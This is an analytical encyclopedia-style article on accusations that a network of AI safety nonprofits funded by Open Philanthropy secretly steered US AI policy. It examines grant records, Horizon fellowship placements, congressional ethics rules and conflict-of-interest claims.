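# Accusations of covert coordination by an AI safety influence network in Washington

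## The allegations and the people they concern

Since October 2023, journalists, researchers, investors and Republican politicians have accused a group of donors and nonprofits of steering American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) toward a focus on catastrophic risk, partly out of public view. Most of the money at issue comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supports think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups, which critics describe as a single network. Much of the dispute is about whether these organizations act together or merely share a patron and a set of beliefs. Defenders call the work ordinary issue advocacy, which tries to change opinion or policy on a subject rather than elect a candidate.

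### The cast

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The controversy began with Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which first brought Open Philanthropy's links to the other organizations to a wide audience.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) is a nonprofit that places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid for its first cohort. RAND, a long-established policy research organization, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was previously the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and then worked in the Biden White House. CSET, a think tank, opened in 2019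 with almost all of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee, organized a public letter in May 2023 warning of a "risk of extinction from AI."

The allegations also concern two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was once a roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Bordelon wrote, an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee the company.

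Many of these people have some connection to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Mosquito nets were an early favorite. Some members later concluded that preventing a disaster on the scale of human extinction should take priority, because such a disaster would also prevent every life that might have followed. This view is called longtermism.

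AI entered this reasoning through two catastrophic risks that the network's members want Washington to address. A system far more capable than people might pursue aims that its makers did not intend and could not correct, and a less capable one might help terrorists build a biological weapon. Only part of the EA movement prioritizes these risks, and people can worry about them without belonging to it. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in EA's early days who now denies any link to the movement.

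### How the accusation grew

Bordelon's article, published on October 13, 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, including fellows in the offices of the three senators whom Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to lead on AI legislation. Seventeen days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

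The charge of secrecy grew stronger as others retold this story. Bordelon called Horizon "little-known," though he had taken several of his facts about the fellows from its own website. He also quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who said of the arrangement, "It's all kind of hidden." Four days later, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarized the article for Fortune's newsletter readers and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." Lazzaro added the word "covertly" without any new reporting. In March 2024, the New York Post ran a headline about EA "secretly placing followers" in the Biden White House. By July, a senator had cited that headline in a footnote to a letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

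Politico returned to the subject in December 2023 with another Bordelon article, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, about RAND's part in drafting the executive order. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) covered a letter in which six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, questioned research grants that a federal standards agency planned to make without open competition. The lawmakers did not name the intended recipients, but two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), a long feature published at the end of the month, quoted an unnamed biosecurity researcher who spoke of "an epic infiltration." In February 2024, Bordelon (2024) reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two groups in the network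 had registered their first lobbyists. Critics called the new lobbying a smokescreen, though registration also put the work on a public record.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, followed up the press reports with official inquiries. On July 1, 2024, he wrote to four agencies about AI staff on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the federal government. In September he asked RAND to explain its role in the executive order. In a letter dated November 21, which FedScoop reported, he asked the Justice Department about a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, and the law on foreign agents. His letter to RAND, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, loosely describes Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm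 of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy is not the charitable arm of either company, and its funds come mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

During 2025 the accusations shifted from government staff to Anthropic and to the shaping of public opinion. In October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. Amodei rejected the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. A few weeks later Sacks widened the accusation, accusing a $1 billion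 "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI.

The largest wave of accusations came in 2026. In April, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on government records about Matheny and a CSET colleague. In May, the same newspaper asked in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) whether effective altruists had launched a campaign fronted by a Trump supporter. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt but saw an organized media strategy behind the announcement. The same week, senior Trump officials began to attack EA by name, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has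 become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, tied organizations that warn about AI to supporters of Anthropic. Wang (2026) went furthest in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in a Stanford student newspaper in late October, alleging a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-ordered slowdown of AI development.

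### Critics who want different things

Three camps make these accusations, and their remedies conflict. The first is researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. It includes Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Venkatasubramanian. These researchers want more regulation of present systems and fear that Congress will devote its limited attention to speculative dangers.

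Investors and advocates of open-source AI want fewer restrictions. Open-source developers publish their models so that anyone can run and alter them, and some safety groups would limit this practice. An IBM executive told Politico in November 2023 that open-source supporters believed "there's a cabal to kill open-source AI." The following month, IBM and Meta launched a consortium to promote open-source AI. Both companies have commercial reasons to oppose limits on it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likewise has reasons to oppose rules that slow new companies.

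Republican politicians form the third camp. Cruz connects AI safety rules with government censorship and the danger of falling behind China, and Trump's officials treat EA as an obstacle to American dominance. Sacks belongs to both this camp and the investors' camp. A few of the most pointed critics belong to none of these camps. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to privately paid staff with conflicts of interest, and their objection would apply whatever those staff believed about AI.

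The camps share a suspicion about who would profit from regulation. Raji thinks licensing advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and Cruz and Sacks say much the same about regulation in general. The suspicion is somewhat more credible because people so opposed to each other share it, but each camp also benefits if its rivals in the policy debate look like paid agents.

Defenders answer that people who agree with one another have openly done what advocates on every subject do. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, including a $10.5 million gift to RAND, with the name of the officer who recommended it. Spokespeople for RAND and CSET told Bordelon that donors have no say over their findings, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies or choose the offices in which fellows work. Moskovitz answered the charge of self-interest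 by pledging to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, told Politico that its members truly believe what they say about AI and deserve credit for seeing the issue early. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about EA, told Fortune that wealthy people taking a risk seriously is no argument against the risk.

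### The five claims

Critics tend to treat five separate claims as one: common funding, coordination, concealment, private gain, and a decisive effect on policy. Each needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept the first while rejecting the other four.

Common funding is the easiest part of the accusations to prove, because grant databases, tax filings and donors' announcements show who paid whom. These records can also show what share of an organization's budget came from one source, which is a better measure of dependence than the existence of a grant. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the groups concerned with AI catastrophe, traces much of their money to a few donors.

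Coordination means that one group adjusts its actions to another's. Raji told Bordelon that the network was "much more coordinated" than its rivals because its members were organized and thought alike. But people who think alike often act alike without communicating. Proving coordination would require a message, an agenda or a participant's testimony showing that one group changed its conduct because of another.

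Concealment includes keeping a sponsor's name off an advertisement, giving false answers and breaching a disclosure rule. A fact published on a web page that few people visit is obscure but not concealed. Refusals to answer are harder to classify. In 2023 Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Neither response hid the relationship, but both left its size unclear.

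The accusation of private gain has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one is that funders or staff stood to profit from policies they promoted. A record of their investments, together with an analysis of who benefits from the policy, could establish this, and ethics rules on conflicts of interest usually require no more. The stronger version is that profit was their motive, which requires evidence of what they said or did when their financial interests conflicted with their stated beliefs. The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer is relevant to his later conduct, but it doesn't resolve whether he had a conflict during the four years he held the shares.

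The claim that the network had a decisive effect is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the network. Cruz pointed out that the 2023 executive order contains all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. Influence could explain the match, but officials might also have already held the same views. Stronger evidence would be a draft in which the network's wording replaced other text, or officials saying that they had changed their minds.

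### Grades of coordination

"Coordination" can mean anything from sharing news to giving orders, and critics seldom specify which they mean. The closer the alleged coordination is to giving orders, the more evidence the accusation needs.

| Grade | What the groups do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared views (not yet coordination) | Reach similar positions separately | Similar language, common training, a common donor |
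| Sharing information | Tell one another about plans, drafts or job openings | Mailing lists, circulated drafts, regular meetings |
| Joint planning | Agree on who will do what, and when | Agendas, a division of tasks, a common timetable |
| Central direction | Take instructions from one body | Orders, and signs that the recipients followed them |

Weiss-Blatt's statement that the movement is "a top down one" belongs in the last row. Wang's phrase "premeditated effort" implies at least joint planning. But as Roytburg observed, Weiss-Blatt's map of several hundred entities shows groups that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate, so the map is evidence for the first row only.

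A common donor can produce that first row alone through selection, by funding people who already agree. In direction, the donor tells grantees what to say or do. Some cases fall between the two. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win further grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the first grant. If Connell's account is right, the donor's money changed what the researchers chose to study, even though the donor gave no order.

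## What grant records show about money and control

Open Philanthropy's online database usually gives the date, amount and purpose of each grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists many of the same grants, so adding the two lists together would count some money twice. Neither list is much use for finding out whether the donor told anyone what to say.

### Sums and purposes

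CSET received the most. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, and explained the decision at length in its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two more grants followed in 2021, one of $8 million in January and a larger one in August. Politico and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported a $42 million grant that year, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million over three years. The gap of about $3 million has no obvious explanation. By the funder's figures, the three grants total $101.9 million.

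Open Philanthropy began supporting RAND in April 2023 with a gift of $5.5 million. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described it as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI," but that phrase is the name of the Open Philanthropy program that made the gift. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny used the money to start a technology policy training program and a research fund on emerging technology and security. He spread the next AI gift more widely, with uses that included RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Smaller gifts, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives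 (2025)*, went to the same programs. The latest payment supports a specific project, Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces the funder's description of it.

| Date | Gift to RAND | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training program, research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | $14 million (first reported as $10 million) | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
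| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Policy training, research fund, graduate school, China center | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
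| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary | Longterm Wiki |

These dates explain why press totals for RAND differ. In mid-October 2023 Politico reported "more than $15 million" by adding the April gift to a $10 million biosecurity gift. The October gift raises the 2023 total to $26 million. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy was listing the biosecurity gift at $14 million, perhaps because it had added money, which brings the 2023 total to $30 million. Totals also depend on whether a reporter counts the biosecurity gift in a story about AI, since a different Open Philanthropy team recommended it. All eight gifts come to $56 million, or $42 million without the biosecurity gift.

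The Center for AI Safety received less, and for a shorter time. Politico's figure of $5.2 million rounds the $5.16 million listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Another $1.4 million paid for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, according to Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists a further $4 million in April 2023. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made what it called an "exit grant" of $1.9 million, enough for about a year of operations. It was therefore winding down its general support for the center in the same month that Politico presented the two as parts of one network.

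Open Philanthropy awarded $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first cohort of Horizon's program, then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. It named all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

These grants to four organizations total about $173 million, nearly three-fifths of it for CSET. The organizations vary widely in how much they depend on Open Philanthropy. CSET has had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, but Open Philanthropy has supplied almost all of its money. RAND is funded mainly by government contracts and would survive without Moskovitz's money, though some of its AI programs might not. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of any organization's funding, and conceded that it was less comfortable with its share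 of funding for most of its grantees in AI risk.

### Money at the president's discretion

Most of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were "to be spent at the discretion of" Matheny rather than on an agreed project. Matheny could decide which programs to support after the money arrived, and Open Philanthropy did not have to approve each study.

Giving Matheny discretion over the money counts somewhat against the claim that the donor directed the work, because a donor who wants particular findings would normally ask for particular work. It is also a very clear case of selection, because Open Philanthropy knew whose judgment it was funding. When it explained the first gift, it praised Matheny's record at CSET, in the White House and at an intelligence research agency he had led. Discretion also does not remove all pressure, since a president who hopes for another gift next year knows what interests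 the donor. And because the discretion was Matheny's, the wording reveals little about how free RAND's other researchers were.

Open Philanthropy had chosen CSET in much the same way, writing in 2019 that Matheny shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. When he left, Open Philanthropy renewed its funding under his successor, Dewey Murdick. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had come from Open Philanthropy.

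Critics rarely mention that the 2019 document also records Open Philanthropy's worry that CSET's work might lead to premature regulation of AI. Open Philanthropy was reassured by its belief that CSET shared this caution. If it had a long-standing plan to bring in licensing for advanced AI, it is odd that it listed regulation among the risks of its largest grant in the field. Its views may well have changed by 2023. But the passage does point to selection, since Open Philanthropy chose CSET partly for views CSET already held.

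### Telling selection from direction

Critics often point out that grantees' recommendations match the donor's opinions. They would match nearly as often if the donor funded groups that already agreed with it as if it told grantees what to recommend, so the match is weak evidence for either explanation.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose a reader begins by thinking selection four times as likely as direction, so that the odds of direction are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a grantee under direction would agree with the donor 95 percent of the time, and a grantee under selection 90 percent of the time. On learning that the two agree about some policy, the reader should multiply the starting odds by the ratio of those percentages:

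1/4 × 95/90 ≈ 0.26, or about 1 to 3.8.

The probability of direction has risen from 20 percent to about 21 percent. Now suppose that the reader finds a written instruction from the donor about what to recommend, and that such a document is thirty times likelier under direction than under selection. The calculation becomes:

1/4 × 30 = 7.5, or 7.5 to 1.

That is a probability of about 88 percent, from a single document.

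Twenty independent agreements would raise the odds of direction from 1:4 to about 3:4. But people chosen for one set of beliefs will agree with their donor on twenty related questions for the same reason, so the twenty examples are not independent and should count for far less. A disagreement is more informative. On the same invented numbers, it is twice as likely under selection as under direction (10 percent against 5), so it would lower the odds of direction from 1:4 to 1:8. It therefore matters whether Levine was right that Open Philanthropy funds many AI policy groups that do not particularly share its concern with catastrophe, and whether CSET's researchers have published work on present-day harms, as its spokesperson said. An outsider could check both claims by reading what the grantees publish.

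Any instructions from a donor would most likely be in grant agreements, correspondence and drafts with the donor's comments, because database entries are only summaries. CSET's Tessa Baker told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy could trust the center to pursue the mission written into its grant agreement. The agreement therefore sets some terms, but a broad mission is very different from an instruction about findings.

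Open Philanthropy published an account of the control it was obtaining through one grant. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and in return Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and took joint responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for, among other things, more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. OpenAI was a laboratory, not a think tank, so the case does not show that Open Philanthropy treated its policy grantees the same way, but it does show that the donor sought a say in the work of at least one grantee.

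The same entry disclosed several personal relationships, but later entries generally do not. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to disclose relationships internally. So if a grant entry from the period critics care most about lists no personal ties, that is not evidence that there were none.

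### The argument for private gain

The accusation of private gain is true only if someone with influence over the grants had a financial interest in an AI company, the grantees promoted rules that would make that company more valuable, and that person received the profit.

Moskovitz had such an interest in Anthropic, having taken part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report from the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. According to the report, the investment was expected to be worth billions, and Moskovitz had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. His links with OpenAI are weaker evidence, because the $30 million was a donation to what was then a nonprofit and bought no shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman also led a $50 million investment in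 Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. OpenAI and Asana later shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

People who made the grants had personal and professional ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017 Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and has since gone to work for Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first CSET grant and recommended several of the gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in 2023. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" of the Anthropic trust, which he had left by May 2024. Karnofsky, however, could expect to share in Anthropic's success because his wife helped found the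 company.

The grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, now has a *Conflict of Interest Policy* for such cases, which requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, close friends, former employers and financial interests. Its lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or recommend that the person withdraw. The policy generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and forbids them to trade in companies on a restricted list. These precautions are sensible, but they apply to staff. The published summary does not cover the donors' own investments, and outsiders cannot see the staff disclosures.

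It is harder to settle whether the grantees promoted rules that would enrich Anthropic. Some did support licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee in 2023, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, also advocated it. Raji suggested that the largest companies would profit, while Levine suggested that their smaller rivals would.

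Levine and Raji may both be right, because they have different competitors in mind. If the rule applies only above some level of capability, a start-up that stays below the threshold pays nothing and gains a small advantage, as Levine said. Raji's point concerns start-ups that want to build the most advanced models, which are the rivals established companies have most reason to fear. They must pay for lawyers, testing and security before they have much revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic can spread the same costs over a large business. The effect depends on where the threshold lies and how much compliance costs.

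The companies' positions only partly fit the accusation. Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, yet his grantees were asking for licensing, which one of the company's founders opposed. Clark may have misjudged what would benefit Anthropic, or spoken for effect, but anyone alleging a plan to enrich the company through licensing has to explain his opposition.

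If Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to charity in 2025, as the Washington Examiner reported, a rise in the company's value no longer makes him richer but gives his charity more to spend. Concern has therefore shifted from one man's fortune to the budget of a whole field. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and one of two main channels for the new wealth from AI companies. TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized. Critics who fear AI itself have made a similar complaint. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies.

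This is a more serious concern than personal enrichment, because it requires no bad faith. Employees of a safety group may go easy on the company whose shares will fund their salaries without noticing it. If the concern is right, these groups will also avoid policies that would hurt Anthropic's value, but some of them want governments to slow AI development, which could hurt it badly. Moskovitz has said on social media that he worries Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. Grants to groups that campaign for binding limits on Anthropic would be better evidence of his priorities than such posts, which require little sacrifice.

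### The Bull Moose Project's totals

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by Bull Moose Project, gives much larger figures. It claims that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It also claims that their political giving exceeds $611 million, with 99.8 percent going to Democrats.

Most of the $5.9 billion is a large foundation's ordinary giving. Coefficient Giving, whose programs include global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, granted $3.9 billion of it. An analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* found that AI safety had received about $336 million of the $2.8 billion granted by 2024, or 12 percent. At that rate, AI safety would have received about $470 million of the $3.9 billion, though its share may have risen since 2024. Even so, the report counts a great deal of money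 unrelated to AI. The $173 million that went to CSET, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and Horizon's first cohort is about 3 percent of the $5.9 billion. The report may also understate Coefficient Giving's total giving, which Semafor puts at $7 billion.

The $611 million political figure combines donors with quite different interests. Moskovitz gave $135 million of it. The other main donors the report names are Reid Hoffman, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic, and FTX once invested $500 million in the company. But a donor's stake in an AI company does not make a donation to a Democratic candidate evidence of an AI campaign, since many wealthy people in technology gave to Democrats for reasons unconnected with AI.

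Bull Moose has also described its own numbers inconsistently. Its president, Buzzetti, wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that the groups had spent $6 billion supporting "Democrats and left-wing causes," a category that would have to include grants for malaria prevention. He applied the 99.8 percent figure to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the report's summary applies it to the whole $611 million. The two groups of donors are unlikely to have produced exactly the same percentage. The New York Post described the $611 million differently, as going to candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organizations.

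Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post critical of both sides, reports that the publisher, the Bull Moose Project, shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. President Trump gave that institute $1 million, and his former chief of staff oversees it. The Post's article quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group, without telling readers that a super PAC backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman runs the group. These connections are the same kind as those between Open Philanthropy and its grantees. They are a good reason to check Bull Moose's figures, but they do not show that anyone told it what to write.

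The $37.8 billion is the least informative of the three totals. It is the value of the 80 percent of their shares that Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away, so it changes with the share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the same promise at $112 billion when the company went public. Buzzetti called the money part of a "fight to manipulate American public opinion," but the founders pledged it to charity in general. The nonprofits hoping for a share of Anthropic's wealth include groups that work on global health and animal welfare.

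## Privately paid staff in Congress and federal agencies

Horizon's fellows became the center of the 2023 controversy because they reported to public officials while private donors paid their salaries. A fellow in a senator's office takes part in the office's daily work, whereas officials can ignore a think tank's research.

### How a fellow reaches an office

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 class, which describes how fellows are selected and placed. Applicants answer written questions, supply references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, and then meet in Washington for a weekend. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows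 decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Once a fellow and an office agree, Horizon pays the salary and the office directs and supervises the work.

Zwetsloot described much the same stages in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most fellows then earned a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. For 2027 the figures are $130,000 and $78,000, and senior fellows, a new grade, start at $190,000. Every fellow also receives $17,000 toward benefits. Junior fellows serve six months and can now work only at think tanks. The others serve a year and may be able to stay for a second.

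According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity in October 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed Heinrich's and Rounds's fellows in the room.

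### Two legal routes

The same article attributed all these placements to the IPA, which it said lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. That is right for agencies but almost certainly wrong for Capitol Hill. The Act covers loans of staff to a "Federal agency," which the text published by GovInfo defines as executive agencies, military departments, the courts and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can add "similar" legislative agencies, but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*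 later repeated the claim that the Act covers Congress.

Only certain organizations can lend staff under the Act. They include nonprofits that advise or train governments or universities, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes federal statutes. Horizon could plausibly meet that description. The agency must also draw up a written agreement. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2023), OPM expects the agreement to cover the goals of the assignment, who pays and supervises the person, and how conflict-of-interest law applies.

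Fellows in Congress are instead subject to their chamber's ethics rules, which in both chambers begin with a ban on private support for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022) traces the House ban to 1977, when a commission concluded that private parties should not pay for the House's official business. A House committee then decided that free labor was no different from money, but made an exception for programs that mainly educate the participant and give no "undue advantage to special interest groups."

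House offices may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, pays her salary while she spends a year with the Science Committee. That committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

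The Senate has a similar exception, and its definition of a fellow fits Horizon's fellows well. It includes recipients of fellowships sponsored by outside bodies such as foundations (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021). Under the committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator must decide whether the program mainly educates the fellow or gets the office's work done. Fellows whose funding comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. This restriction predates Horizon and also appears in the committee's 2013 guidance, *Prohibition on Unofficial Office Accounts*.

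Horizon's program does not fit the educational condition well. Open Philanthropy told prospective fellows on its website that their work would include "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress about technology. Both are ordinary duties of a legislative office, and the fellow is the one educating the senator. But other programs advertise the same kind of work. *What we have done*, by TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technology fellows in Congress since 2016, lists helping to organize the Senate hearing with Sam Altman and helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies. If the Senate read the condition strictly, it would probably lose most of its technology fellows, whoever paid them.

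The restriction on fellows with a single main funder is harder to apply. Open Philanthropy paid for the whole first cohort, including two fellows in the Senate. For later years, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 percent, which partly answers the question about Horizon's funding that Zwetsloot left unanswered in 2023. On these figures, no single named funder supplied most of the money over the three years. But Good Ventures made its grant in 2023, and Horizon spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the grant could have covered more than four years at that rate. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation passed on another $6.5 million from donors not identified in that figure.

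Even if Moskovitz and Tuna were the main funders, it would be unclear which work the fellows had to avoid, because the Senate's guidance does not define an "interest." If the word covers only money, the problem is Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. If it also covers the causes a donor cares about, the guidance would have barred the first two Senate fellows from work on catastrophic AI risk, and would also bar many fellows sponsored by charities from work on those charities' causes. The Ethics Committee says such questions depend on the facts and encourages offices to ask it for advice.

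### Conflict of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight took the stricter view, telling Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers when their backers might gain. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. He went too far in describing Horizon's fellows as the AI industry's own staffers, because their money came from a philanthropist who had invested in the industry. But his objection to the conflict of interest did not depend on showing that any fellow had favored Anthropic.

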